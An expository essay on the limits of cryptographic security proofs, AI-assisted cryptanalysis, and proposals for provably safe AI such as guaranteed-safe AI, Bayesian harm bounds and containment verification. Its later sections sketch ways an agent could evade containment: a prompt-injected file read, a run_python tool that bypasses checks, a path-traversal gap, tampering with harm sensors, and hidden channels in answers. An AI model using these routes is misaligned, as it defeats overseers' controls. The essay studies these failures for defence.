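A security proof usually works by reduction. It shows that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve the hard problem. For a scheme that produces digital signatures, the argument goes roughly as follows:

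1. Imagine a program that can forge signatures.
2. The cryptographer writes a second program, which disguises the hard problem as a public key and gives it to the forger.
3. The forged signature contains enough information for the second program to work out the answer to the hard problem.
4. A fast forger would therefore make the hard problem easy. If the problem really is hard, no fast forger exists.

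The second program usually has to do more work than the forger, and the more extra work it needs, the weaker the proof's guarantee. A scheme has 128 bits of security if the best attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. Suppose 2⁴⁰ keys are in use, and the second program has to hide the hard problem in one of them without knowing which one the forger will attack. It guesses correctly once in 2⁴⁰ attempts, so on average it has to run the forger 2⁴⁰ times. If the hard problem takes 2¹²⁸ steps, the proof rules out only forgers that need fewer than 2¹²⁸ / 2⁴⁰ = 2⁸⁸ steps.

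At a billion billion steps a second, 2¹²⁸ steps would take about 11 trillion years, but 2⁸⁸ steps would take about ten years. A designer can make up for the loss by choosing a version of the problem that takes 2¹⁶⁸ steps, but this makes the scheme slower and its keys larger. Many designers instead ignore the loss when they choose key sizes.

When a reduction is loose, meaning it has a large loss, a faster attack sometimes exists, though the looseness alone does not show that one does. In *Another Look at Tightness*, Chatterjee, Menezes and Sarkar (2011) describe an attacker who wants any one user's key. If 2⁴⁰ users with random 128-bit keys all authenticate the same message, the attacker can check each guess against all of them at once, and will probably find a key after about 2⁸⁸ guesses.

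### The dispute over "provable security"

Neal Koblitz, one of the two inventors of elliptic-curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes started a long argument about such proofs with *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2004). They objected that the phrase leads people to expect an unconditional guarantee. They also calculated what one theorem guaranteed for a well-known random number generator at its recommended size. The loss in the proof was so large that the theorem ruled out only attackers who compute for less than one step.

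The proofs can also be wrong. Bellare and Rogaway published a method of preparing messages for RSA in 1994, and Victor Shoup found a gap in its security proof seven years later. In 2005 the designer of a key-exchange scheme called HMQV left out a customary check on public keys because a proof seemed to show it was unnecessary. Menezes found a mistake in the proof and attacks that the check would have prevented, so relying on the proof had increased the risk.

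Oded Goldreich replied in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006) that Koblitz and Menezes had misunderstood what theoretical research is for. Ivan Damgård (2007) was more conciliatory and asked theorists and practitioners to think harder about what a proof means for a real system. Defenders can also point out that other cryptographers soon repaired the 1994 method's proof for use with RSA, and that a designer who knows the loss can choose larger keys. Reductions also let researchers concentrate on attacking a few hard problems instead of hundreds of separate schemes, but this works only if many people have studied those problems. Koblitz and Menezes (2010) later criticised the growing number of proofs that rely on complicated new assumptions, some invented for a single scheme.

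### A Wi-Fi handshake that was proved secure

Sometimes the proof is correct and the problem is hard, but the threat model leaves out what the attacker does. When a phone joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh key. Changhua He and colleagues proved in 2005 that this handshake keeps the key secret. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published KRACK, an attack that worked on nearly every Wi-Fi device without revealing the key.

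Wi-Fi encrypts each packet with the key and a counter. A device must never use the same counter value twice with the same key, because an attacker can compare the two packets and may be able to work out what they contain. The handshake's third message tells the device to start using the key. If the access point receives no reply, it sends that message again, so an attacker within radio range can force a repeat by blocking the reply. Many devices responded to the repeated message by reinstalling the key and restarting the counter.

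The proof covered how the two sides agree on a key, but not when a device starts using the key or what then happens to the counter. The seL4 proofs similarly left out timing, but seL4's developers had said so in advance. KRACK was easier to fix than Spectre, because a software update could stop devices from restarting the counter. In 2020 Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger published a proof for the corrected handshake that models the counters.

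### SIKE and HAWK

A hardness assumption is more difficult to repair, because a scheme usually has nothing else to rely on. Two such assumptions failed while the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was choosing post-quantum schemes, which are meant to resist quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography.

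SIKE was a method for agreeing on a key, based on an idea from 2011. Its security depended on a secret map between two elliptic curves being hard to find. Each side also published where its map sends certain points, so that the other side could complete the calculation. In July 2022 NIST kept SIKE for further study. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru used the published points and a theorem from 1997 to recover the secret. Their program broke the smallest proposed version in about an hour on a single processor core. The attack does not work on schemes that keep these points secret, so the general problem of finding maps between curves may still be hard.

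The signature scheme HAWK used lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Its designers' first hardness assumption failed in 2024, when Luo and colleagues used a symmetry in the grid to break it. The designers amended the assumption to exclude that symmetry. Van Gent and Pulles (*HAWK*, 2025) then proved that anyone who knew a suitable symmetry of the secret key's own lattice could halve the scheme's bits of security. They did not know whether an attacker could find one. Pulles (*Hawk*, 2025) presented the result at a NIST conference that September. NIST nevertheless advanced HAWK to the third round in May 2026, as one of nine candidates, according to The Hacker News (2026).

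Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the model Claude Mythos Preview found the symmetry in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The researcher in charge was not an expert on lattices and mostly gave advice on managing the project. HAWK had by then passed two years of expert review. The attack reduced the work needed to break HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had offered as a target, from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The full-sized versions remained impractical to break, but they would have needed keys twice as large to regain their intended security, and small keys were much of HAWK's appeal.

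HAWK's designers withdrew it about 17 hours after the attack became public, according to Qtonic Quantum's *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS* (2026). Anthropic had sent them the attack in June, so they had more than those 17 hours to decide.

Both failures had early signs. Christophe Petit showed in 2017 that SIKE's extra points could help an attacker against some altered versions of the scheme, five years before anyone broke SIKE itself. For HAWK, van Gent and Pulles had described exactly what an attacker should look for. Neither result proved that the scheme was broken, but a published attack on a close variant, or a proof that some missing piece would be enough for an attack, could have been a threshold for halting adoption until someone settled the question. No harm was done, because both schemes were still candidates.

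### The findings of November and December 2026

On 30 November, Anthropic published results about lattices that are relevant to cryptographic schemes already in use. NIST's main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, both use structured lattices, whose repeating pattern keeps the keys small. The most prominent result is a method that a quantum computer could use to exploit that pattern.

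The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the new attack needs far more computation than the best earlier attacks on these standards. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few for it to break the smallest versions. The attack matters because of how the computation it needs grows with the size of the lattice.

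An attack can be better in theory but useless in practice, as two invented formulas show. Suppose the old attack on a lattice of size n takes 2^(n/2) steps and the new one takes 2^(20 × (log₂ n)²). If n is 256, the old attack takes 2¹²⁸ steps and the new one 2¹²⁸⁰. If n is 65,536, the old attack takes 2³²⁷⁶⁸ steps and the new one 2⁵¹²⁰. The new attack is faster only for lattices much larger than anyone uses. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and become stronger by adding more components, so their larger versions are no closer to the sizes at which the new attack is faster.

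Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on the main lattice schemes, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, which lack the repeating pattern. Some of its other results strengthen the theoretical case for these lattices. CIRG expects the new attack to improve, but advises organisations to keep moving to the post-quantum standards, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources. On 3 December NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

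A separate and more urgent set of findings remains secret. On 2 December US security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight large technology companies supported this advice.

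Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at both companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, not in anyone's software, and "have always existed". They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods.

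Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, tries to infer what broke from the NSA's instructions. The NSA tells operators to look for elliptic curves other than two of the larger ones, which implies that the common 256-bit curves are a concern, but it still allows RSA as a temporary measure. Valsorda concludes that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers thought, and that the attack runs on ordinary computers. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier has heard from a reliable source that one such curve, P-256, is broken. However, Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes a post by Cloudflare's chief executive, whose company was briefed, advising people to assume that RSA is affected too.

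Cryptographers call a scheme broken if any attack on it is clearly faster than the designers intended, even if the attack is impractical. For example, an attack that takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps breaks a scheme designed to require 2¹²⁸, but nobody could carry it out today.

| Case | What failed | What did not |
|---|---|---|
| KRACK, 2017 | The threat model, which left out repeated use of a key | The proof that the key stays secret |
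| SIKE, 2022 | The hardness assumption, for every proposed size | The general problem of finding maps between curves |
| HAWK, July 2026 | About half the bits of security | Other lattice schemes |
| Lattice results, November 2026 | A belief about how fast security grows with lattice size | ML-KEM and ML-DSA at the sizes in use |
| Secret findings, December 2026 | Some cryptography now in use, possibly 256-bit elliptic curves | NIST's post-quantum standards |

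### Security margins

The simplest defence is to make a scheme stronger than it needs to be. Many ciphers, for example, scramble a message by repeating the same operation in rounds. Researchers attack versions with fewer rounds to see how close they can get to breaking the full cipher.

Claude Mythos Preview also worked on LEA, a cipher with 24 rounds. The best published attack on a 13-round version needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages, far too many to be practical. Anthropic reports that the model found an attack on the same version that runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. LEA's other 11 rounds still protect its users. The model also sped up the best attack on seven rounds of AES, the most widely used cipher of this kind, by a factor of 200 to 800, but that attack remains impractical, and the full version of AES has at least ten rounds.

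Security margins work well when attacks improve gradually. They would not have protected SIKE, because the attack also broke its largest version within a day, and a version large enough to resist the attack would have been too slow to use. CIRG recommends that those adopting NIST's standards use the highest security level each application can support.

### Hybrid schemes

A hybrid scheme combines two methods and stays secure as long as at least one of them is unbroken. To agree on a key, the two sides run both methods and mix the two resulting secrets into one key. An attacker who learns only one secret can't work out the key. For signatures, the recipient accepts a message only if both signatures are valid.

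In 2019 Google and Cloudflare tested such a hybrid, which included SIKE, on real connections between Chrome browsers and Cloudflare's servers. They did not trust SIKE on its own, so they ran it alongside X25519, a conventional elliptic-curve method. When researchers broke SIKE three years later, someone who had recorded those connections could recover the SIKE secret but not the X25519 one, and so could not read the messages.

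But X25519 uses a 256-bit curve, so if Valsorda's inference is right, the second half of that hybrid is now weak too, and the recordings from 2019 may become readable. The hybrid would still have protected them for several years after SIKE failed.

How much a hybrid helps depends on how likely its parts are to fail together. Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone breaks the first method within ten years, and a 10% chance that someone breaks the second. If the two are independent, the chance that both break is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%. If any discovery that breaks the first also breaks the second, the chance is 5%. The true figure is probably somewhere between. For example, if there is a 1% chance of one discovery that breaks both, and the remaining risk is independent, the chance that both break is about 1.4%, nearly three times the independent figure.

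The hybrid is at least as secure as the stronger method alone, except that programmers might make mistakes in the extra code. It helps most when the two methods rely on different mathematics. Even then, a new AI model could be a common cause of failure in both, as it may have been for the proof checkers. A large quantum computer would break X25519, so a hybrid of X25519 and a post-quantum method has only one layer of protection against a quantum attacker.

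The NSA had long discouraged hybrids but now permits one that combines X25519 with ML-KEM, a change Valsorda attributes to the hurry to adopt post-quantum cryptography. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, was surprised by the agency's advice because the post-quantum algorithms are all relatively new. The permitted hybrid is a reasonable compromise because users don't have to rely entirely on either the old method or the new one.

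### Replacing a broken algorithm

Users of an algorithm need a replacement, and a quick way to switch to it, before the algorithm breaks. NIST chose a second method for agreeing on keys, HQC, in March 2025. HQC relies on the difficulty of correcting errors in certain codes instead of on lattices, so it could take over if ML-KEM failed. But Moody (2025), in *Ending of the 4th Round*, expected the final standard to take about two years. CIRG wants standards bodies to approve more schemes of different kinds, even if they are less efficient.

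In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Otto (2026) describes agility, the ability to change algorithms quickly, as the real measure of readiness. But if a system supports several algorithms, an attacker may be able to make it use the weakest one. The Logjam attack of 2015 did this to web servers that still accepted weak keys from the 1990s. A system therefore also has to let its operators remove an old algorithm after replacing it.

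Signatures are harder to migrate than encryption. Once a browser and a server both use a post-quantum method to agree on keys, their later conversations are safe from anyone who only records them. But if the browser still accepts old signatures, an attacker who can forge one can impersonate the server. As Valsorda points out, authentication becomes secure only when every vulnerable option has been removed.

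Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward the date for finishing the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. Soghoian warns that rushed migrations cost more and can take important systems down, and that organisations are deciding how to respond without knowing which algorithms are affected. Organisations that already have a list of where they use each algorithm, and have practised replacing one, will find it easier to migrate quickly without causing failures.

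### What migration cannot repair

Replacing an algorithm protects only future messages. Anyone who has recorded encrypted traffic can keep it until an attack becomes practical, and the NSA says adversaries are already doing this.

Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for 30 years and takes three years, starting now, to replace its encryption. Ten years from now, seven years after the hospital finishes, somebody breaks the old method. An attacker who recorded the hospital's traffic can then read everything it sent during the three-year migration, at least 20 years too early. To protect that data, the hospital would have had to migrate before sending it.

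The harm depends on what the messages contain. The hospital can change a password from an old message, but not a patient's diagnosis. For this reason Valsorda would replace key exchange first. Signatures are different because nobody can impersonate a server in a conversation that ended years ago, although a forger might still produce a contract that appears old.

### What years of failed attacks are worth

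Because nobody can test a hardness assumption the way an engineer tests valves, the main evidence for it is that many capable people have tried to solve the problem and failed. This is better evidence than a long run of ordinary use, because these people look for the weakest point, as a real attacker would. NIST therefore invites attacks on its candidates. For instance, *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2* (Liu, 2025), sent in December 2025, asked researchers to look for attacks on the schemes and errors in their security proofs. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that confidence should come from surviving such scrutiny, not from an absence of attacks.

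But years of failed human attempts to break a scheme mainly rule out attacks that humans are likely to find. For example, a scheme might have a 10% chance of a flaw that specialists would have a 20% chance of finding each year, and a 5% chance of a deeper flaw that only a much stronger searcher could find. The chance of the first kind of flaw falls to about 1.2% after ten years without a break, and to about 0.01% after 30. The chance of the deeper flaw does not fall, because humans would have failed to find it whether or not it existed, and it is now slightly above 5%.

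That 5% matters when a stronger searcher arrives. Cryptographers had studied elliptic curves for about 40 years, so if the 256-bit curves are weak, this may be what happened. In September, Pimpale (2026) had warned in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that AI might break the uncertain assumptions behind public-key encryption.

The stronger searcher can also provide better evidence of safety. If an AI search has an 80% chance of finding either kind of flaw when it exists, and the search finds nothing, the total chance of a flaw in the 30-year-old scheme falls from 5.6% to about 1.2%. In this example, another century of unsuccessful human attacks would not lower it that far. Valsorda takes the lattice results as evidence of this kind, because they suggest that the AI companies have examined ML-KEM and ML-DSA and that this distant attack was the best they could find.

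A failed search for attacks is weak evidence of security if the searcher gave up early. When Anthropic first asked Claude to improve the attacks on AES, the model replied that there was nothing easy to find in such a well-studied cipher. It found the faster attack only after a researcher repeatedly told it to look for something new. In the search that broke HAWK, one of the two AI agents working on the crucial idea initially rejected it as infeasible. If either search had stopped there, the reported failure would have made the scheme look safer than it was.

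CIRG therefore asks AI companies to publish their failures as well as their successes, including which systems resisted attack and how much effort went into each attempt. Current policy is moving in the opposite direction. Soghoian cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA has shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography and proposed rules for any future work, including that the agency see the findings first. It makes sense to keep a working attack secret until people have had time to migrate. But if failed attacks are also kept secret, the public can't tell whether an algorithm has survived a serious AI search for weaknesses or was never tested that way.

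## Proposals for AI with proved safety guarantees

Now that AI models can find flaws that specialists missed for years, as one did with HAWK, a long record without failures is weaker evidence that a system is safe. Some researchers conclude that people should let a powerful AI act only when there is a proof that its actions are safe. Such a proof would guarantee safety only if its assumptions about the world, about harm and about how the AI can act were correct.

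### The case for proof

*Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) makes the boldest proposal. It starts from the fact that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false statement or do what is provably impossible. Checking a proof is easy, even though finding one may take superhuman ability, and the paper cites a proof checker that is only 300 lines long. People could therefore use a proof from an AI they do not trust, provided the checker has no faults like those in Lean.

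Tegmark and Omohundro propose using neural networks to discover how to do a task, but generally not running them afterwards, because their inner workings are too messy to verify. AI tools would turn what a network had learned into ordinary code with a proof that it meets a specification. Computer chips would run only code that has such a proof. If a terrorist group tried to use AI to make and spread a virus, the design software, the data centre, the DNA synthesis machine and the drones would each require a proof of safety before operating. These checks provide defence in depth, though one mistake in a shared specification could defeat several of them.

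They also argue that this is the only path to controlling a very powerful AI. Gödel's completeness theorem, which is different from his better-known incompleteness theorems, implies that any statement true in every situation the axioms allow has a proof. They reason that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful AI may well find.

If the axioms describe a system completely, as they can for a program on an idealised computer, the lack of a safety proof shows that the system can violate the safety requirement. If the description is incomplete, the lack of a proof shows only that the description allows a violation. Someone who knows how much gas a tank's valve can release, but not how much the compressor delivers, can't prove that the tank won't burst, even though the actual compressor may be small enough that it won't. Engineers can also make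 the more dangerous error of using a false description to prove that an unsafe tank is safe, so the argument supports distrusting unproved systems more than it supports trusting proved ones.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose 17 authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, makes a more cautious proposal. It counts an AI system as "guaranteed safe" if the system comes with a quantitative guarantee, which may be a limit on the probability of harm instead of a proof that harm is impossible. The AI can remain a black box, because a verifier can check each output before it takes effect.

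Suppose an AI controls the compressor that fills the gas tank. The guarantee has three parts, each with its own assumptions:

- The world model describes what the AI's actions will do. Here, running the compressor at full power raises the pressure by at most 0.15 bar a minute. This assumes that nothing else heats or fills the tank.
- The safety specification describes which outcomes are acceptable. Here, the pressure must stay below 6 bar, so that the relief valve never has to release gas. This assumes that high pressure is the only danger, but a cracked pipe could leak gas at 4 bar.
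- The verifier checks the AI's plan against the other two parts. This assumes that the verifier is sound and that the compressor carries out the plan it checked.

The pressure is 4 bar, and the AI asks to run the compressor at full power for ten minutes. The model predicts at most 5.5 bar, so the verifier approves. It would also approve if there were a fire beside the tank, because the model doesn't include fires.

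Dalrymple and colleagues expect world models to contain errors, and one of their remedies is to make the model pessimistic. Such a model, called an overapproximation, allows for everything that could really happen, along with some things that couldn't. If the model allows the pressure to rise by up to 0.25 bar a minute, a ten-minute plan could bring it to 6.5 bar, so the verifier rejects that plan but would accept a seven-minute one. The tank fills more slowly, but the guarantee still holds if there is a small fire or the compressor is slightly stronger. Nobody can model people accurately, so the model can specify a set of possible behaviours for them, and the verifier must check that the plan is safe for each one.

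Another remedy is to use several world models, or a probability distribution over them, and to include the remaining doubt in the guarantee. Suppose that at each step the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong, given that it has been right so far. A plan proved safe for n steps then has a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ of being safe in reality. If ε is one in 10,000 and a step lasts one second, a plan lasting 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, has at least a 90% chance of being safe. For a full day, the formula guarantees only about 0.02%. The real system may be far safer, but the proof can't show that. The value of ε is also somebody's judgement, like the doubt x in the assessments of reactor software.

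Short plans and monitoring for signs that the model is wrong both help here. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens, and a simple backup controller that takes over if the two differ. The backup has to suit the system, since switching off a self-driving car's controller on a motorway would be dangerous. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) describes a design in which the verifier checks only that the next few steps leave the system in a state from which the backup can recover, so it does not have to show that the main controller is safe indefinitely.

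For the tank, the backup might stop the compressor if the pressure rises faster than 0.25 bar a minute. That would deal with an unexpectedly powerful compressor but would not put out a fire.

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that their approach makes its assumptions explicit so that regulators and the public can challenge them. This is an advantage over a safety argument based only on tests, but a world model makes explicit only the assumptions its developers thought to include.

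### When nobody knows which theory is right

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, derive a limit on the probability of harm when several theories of the world fit the evidence. They imagine a committee in which each member holds a different theory and one of them, nobody knows which, is right. If the committee uses the highest estimate of risk from any member, the true risk cannot exceed that estimate. A majority vote lacks this guarantee because the member who is right could be outvoted.

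The method drops theories that the evidence has made implausible, because a committee with a member for every conceivable theory would almost never allow anything. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it.

Suppose there are three theories, each with a starting probability of one third, and α is 0.1%. After some observations, an AI asks to take an action, and the theories disagree about the danger:

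| Theory | Probability after the observations | Chance that the action causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9.95% | 5% |
| C | 0.05% | 90% |

If the acceptable risk is 1%, a rule that averages over the theories allows the action, because the average chance of harm is about 0.6%. The cautious rule drops C but keeps B, which puts the risk at 5%, so it blocks the action. Like conservative Bayesian inference for reactor software, the cautious rule uses the most pessimistic belief that the evidence still supports.

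The rule is unlikely to drop the true theory, because the true theory tends to predict the observations well. Bengio and colleagues prove that the chance of the true theory's probability ever falling below a fraction δ of its starting value is at most δ. In the example, the rule can drop a theory only if its probability falls below 0.1%, which is 0.3% of its starting value. The chance that the rule ever drops the true theory is therefore at most 0.3%, however long the AI runs. The proof does not require the observations to be independent, which matters because an AI's actions affect what it sees next.

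With a million theories that start out equally likely, α would have to be below one in 100 million to keep the chance of dropping the true one under 1%. This would make the rule more cautious, because it would keep theories that the evidence had made extremely unlikely, and the decision would depend on the most alarming of them.

Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated agent that chose among ten actions and "exploded" if its reward exceeded a threshold. When α was close to 0, the agent rarely exploded, but the rule blocked almost every action. When α was close to 1, the rule rarely blocked anything and the agent exploded often. Values in between performed about as well as simple averaging, and sometimes worse, with more explosions and less reward. There were 1,024 possible theories, so the theorem guarantees something only if α is below about one in 1,000. The test therefore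 supports the mathematics but does not yet show that the rule is useful.

The theorem also assumes that the true theory is on the list with a starting probability above zero, because no amount of evidence can raise a probability of zero. If the list had consisted of TEPCO's 145 tsunami simulations, all of them would have agreed on the wrong answer, because none included a large earthquake off Fukushima. Bengio and colleagues hope that future bounds will need only partial theories, which describe what might go wrong without explaining everything else.

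Their bound also depends on how people record harm. One theory might predict when harm happens, and another when somebody records it. As long as the records are accurate, no observation can distinguish the two theories. If the AI disables a sensor and the records become false, new evidence will favour the wrong theory. Bengio and colleagues reply that with a small enough α, the rule will very probably keep both theories until the first false record. If the correct theory counts tampering as harm, the rule can block the first attempt.

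In practice, a neural network would have to estimate all these probabilities. Bengio and colleagues list errors in its estimates as an open problem, including that the AI might learn to propose actions whose danger the network underestimates.

### Proving the container instead of the AI

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) avoids modelling most of the world. It proves a property of an agentic framework, the software that takes an AI model's output and carries out actions such as reading a file. The proof allows the AI to choose any action on a fixed list at any time, so it holds whatever the AI's capabilities or goals. The paper compares this to a pressure relief valve, which opens regardless of what raised the pressure.

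Their argument uses two descriptions of the framework, a simple one that captures its safety rules and a detailed one of how it operates:

1. Prove that the simple version never breaks the rules, whatever sequence of actions the AI chooses.
2. Prove that the two versions start in matching states, and that whenever the detailed version responds to an action, the simple version can respond to the same action in a matching way.
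3. Prove that if the simple version's response obeys the rules, so does the matching response of the detailed version.

It follows step by step that the detailed version never breaks the rules either. Greater intelligence would not help an AI break them, because the proof covers every action it could choose.

Moon and Varshney applied this to PocketFlow, a very small framework, with four kinds of action. The agent may read files only in its workspace folder, use only approved tools and take only a limited number of steps. AI models wrote the formal descriptions and proofs, and Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, checked each part in a few seconds. Dafny then translated the verified program into Python, in which it runs.

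The published trusted base consists of:

- the safety rules;
- the definitions of which states and events in the two versions match;
- the assumption that the agent can affect the outside world only through the listed actions, which Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity;
- a small piece of code that converts the AI's output into a listed action;
- Dafny's verifier and compiler.

The AI, its training and its instructions are not part of the trusted base. This omission is remarkable for an AI safety argument, but it makes the argument depend on the assumption of effect exclusivity.

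Suppose an agent's workspace is the folder /work, and its only approved tool translates text. Instructions on a malicious web page lead the agent to try to read /private/keys.txt. The framework checks the path and blocks the read because the file is outside the workspace. The theorem covers this case, and the framework would also block the read if the agent had planned the theft itself or if this were its hundredth attempt.

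Now suppose the owner adds a tool called run_python to the approved list. The agent asks to use it and supplies a two-line script that opens /private/keys.txt. The framework finds run_python on the list and starts it. The script gets the file directly from the operating system, so the framework never receives a request to read it. The agent now has the keys, even though every action the framework handled obeyed the rules. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't cover this case because effect exclusivity was false.

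Moon and Varshney warn that a general-purpose tool like this reduces the guarantee to what the tool itself enforces. They recommend running the framework inside a sandbox, which would limit what the script could reach. But sandboxes have faults too, and they cite a Linux flaw, disclosed in April 2026, that had gone unnoticed for nearly a decade.

An agent could also do harm using only the listed actions. For example, it could send a convincing lie with an approved email tool, and Moon and Varshney say that their method does not cover truthfulness. The rules themselves can be too weak. The formal version of PocketFlow's reading rule requires a file's path to start with the workspace's path. The path /work/../private/keys.txt starts with /work, but ".." means "go up one folder", so it leads to the forbidden file. This request would satisfy the rule unless another part of the program simplifies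 paths first.

### A proved rule with nothing to check

One of Moon and Varshney's experiments produced a safety property that was proved but empty. They worried that an AI writing a specification might describe what the code already does, so the code would meet it automatically. They therefore had the AI write the safety rules without seeing the code. For comparison, they also had it write them when it could see everything.

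The program in the comparison was an agent that reads documents from an approved list. The template for its safety rules had no place to record documents, but it had a record of tool calls and a rule that every call must be to an approved tool. The AI that couldn't see the code treated reading a document as a kind of tool call, so the rule applied to documents. The AI that could see the code left the record of tool calls empty, because documents are not tools. Every call in an empty record is to an approved tool, so Dafny accepted the proof even though the proof placed no limit on which documents the agent could read.

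The specification had also passed three automatic quality checks, but these tested a different part of the proof. Two of them deliberately damaged the proof to confirm that Dafny would then reject it. Moon and Varshney recommend also checking that each rule has something to apply to in at least one possible run. Anyone who relies on such a proof could run a similar test by requesting an action that the rule should forbid and seeing whether the system refuses it.

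### Whether anyone can model the world

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) is the best-known criticism of these proposals. Dickson argues that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody has a proof about how any engineered system will behave in the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk. Perfect software would therefore lower the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

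Dickson's main example is the proposal that DNA synthesis machines should require a proof of safety. Predicting exactly what a new virus would do to someone might require simulating a whole human body, with its 36 trillion cells. In 2022 researchers could simulate 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. The simulation would also have to start from detailed measurements of the body. A map of one millionth of a human brain took Google's scientists years and filled 1.4 petabytes, or 1.4 million gigabytes.

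Omohundro replied that the proposal was much narrower. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine can't make anything else. *Provably Safe Systems* does mention designs that are "provably safe for humans", so Dickson's reading was reasonable, but the narrower proposal is much more practical. Its proof would not protect anyone from a dangerous sequence that the board approved by mistake.

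Ammann, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, answers that to show a virus can't infect people, it would be enough to show that none of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. This test is an overapproximation, since it would also block some useful gene therapies, but it wouldn't require simulating the body. Ammann acknowledges that it would still be very hard to do. It would also miss sequences that cause harm in other ways, such as the genome of a virus that kills crops.

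Dickson also describes the advocates as promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe objected that the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues allows for probabilities and does not depend on a zero failure rate. That is correct, but Tegmark and Omohundro wrote about systems that provably cannot do harm.

Dickson also objects that a buyer can't tell whether the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Ammann suggests cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular machine. Someone would still have to make sure that nobody had tampered with the hardware.

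Dickson expected AI to help write proofs, but not to help model the world until it was too late. AI has since written proofs millions of lines long, so the first half of that prediction has held up well. Ammann expects AI to help with modelling too, by suggesting parts of a model and looking for surprising cases that the model gets wrong, while people review the result. The main disagreement is still whether that will be enough for complicated physical systems.

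### "Vaporware"

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proofs relative to a world model have only "moved" the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time directly on threat modelling, and also argues that today's neural networks are far too large to verify. Ammann agrees that they are too large, but points out that the proposed proofs are about the AI's outputs and a model of the world, so nobody has to verify the network.

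In a comment on Ammann's essay, Hatfield-Dodds called the approach "vaporware" and complained that its advocates discuss well-understood, closed settings when asked whether it is feasible, but present it as essential for AI in general when asked why it matters. Ammann partly concedes this in the essay, saying that the approach suits power grids and supply chains but not chatbots. Another commenter thought "vaporware" unfair for a proposal less than a year old. The PocketFlow proof is now a working example of part of the idea, though a very small one with no model of the physical world.

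Hatfield-Dodds also said that monitoring a system would be pointless if its safety were really guaranteed, but that is true only if the guarantee is unconditional. When a guarantee depends on the tank's pressure rising by no more than 0.25 bar a minute, measuring the pressure is the obvious way to check whether the guarantee still holds. The name "guaranteed safe AI" makes it easy to forget the condition, though.

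Even a correct answer could carry a hidden message or manipulate the person who reads it. Ammann suggests asking only questions for which the AI can prove that its answer is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, so its choice would convey at most one bit of information. Another commenter noted that the time the AI takes to answer could convey more, the kind of leak that Spectre exploited. Few useful tasks have exactly one correct answer, so this protection would greatly limit what people could ask.

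### An incompleteness theorem

Hasan (2026) makes a more abstract objection in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million repeated zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, while a million random digits almost certainly need a program about as long as the data.

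Hasan considers records that each contain an AI's input, its output and the policy it must follow. Hasan proves that every sound verifier has a complexity limit such that it can't prove, for any record, the combined statement "this record complies with the policy *and* its complexity is above the limit". If it could, a short program could search through all possible proofs until it found such a proof, then print the record. The record would then have a short description, which contradicts the proved statement that its complexity is above the limit.

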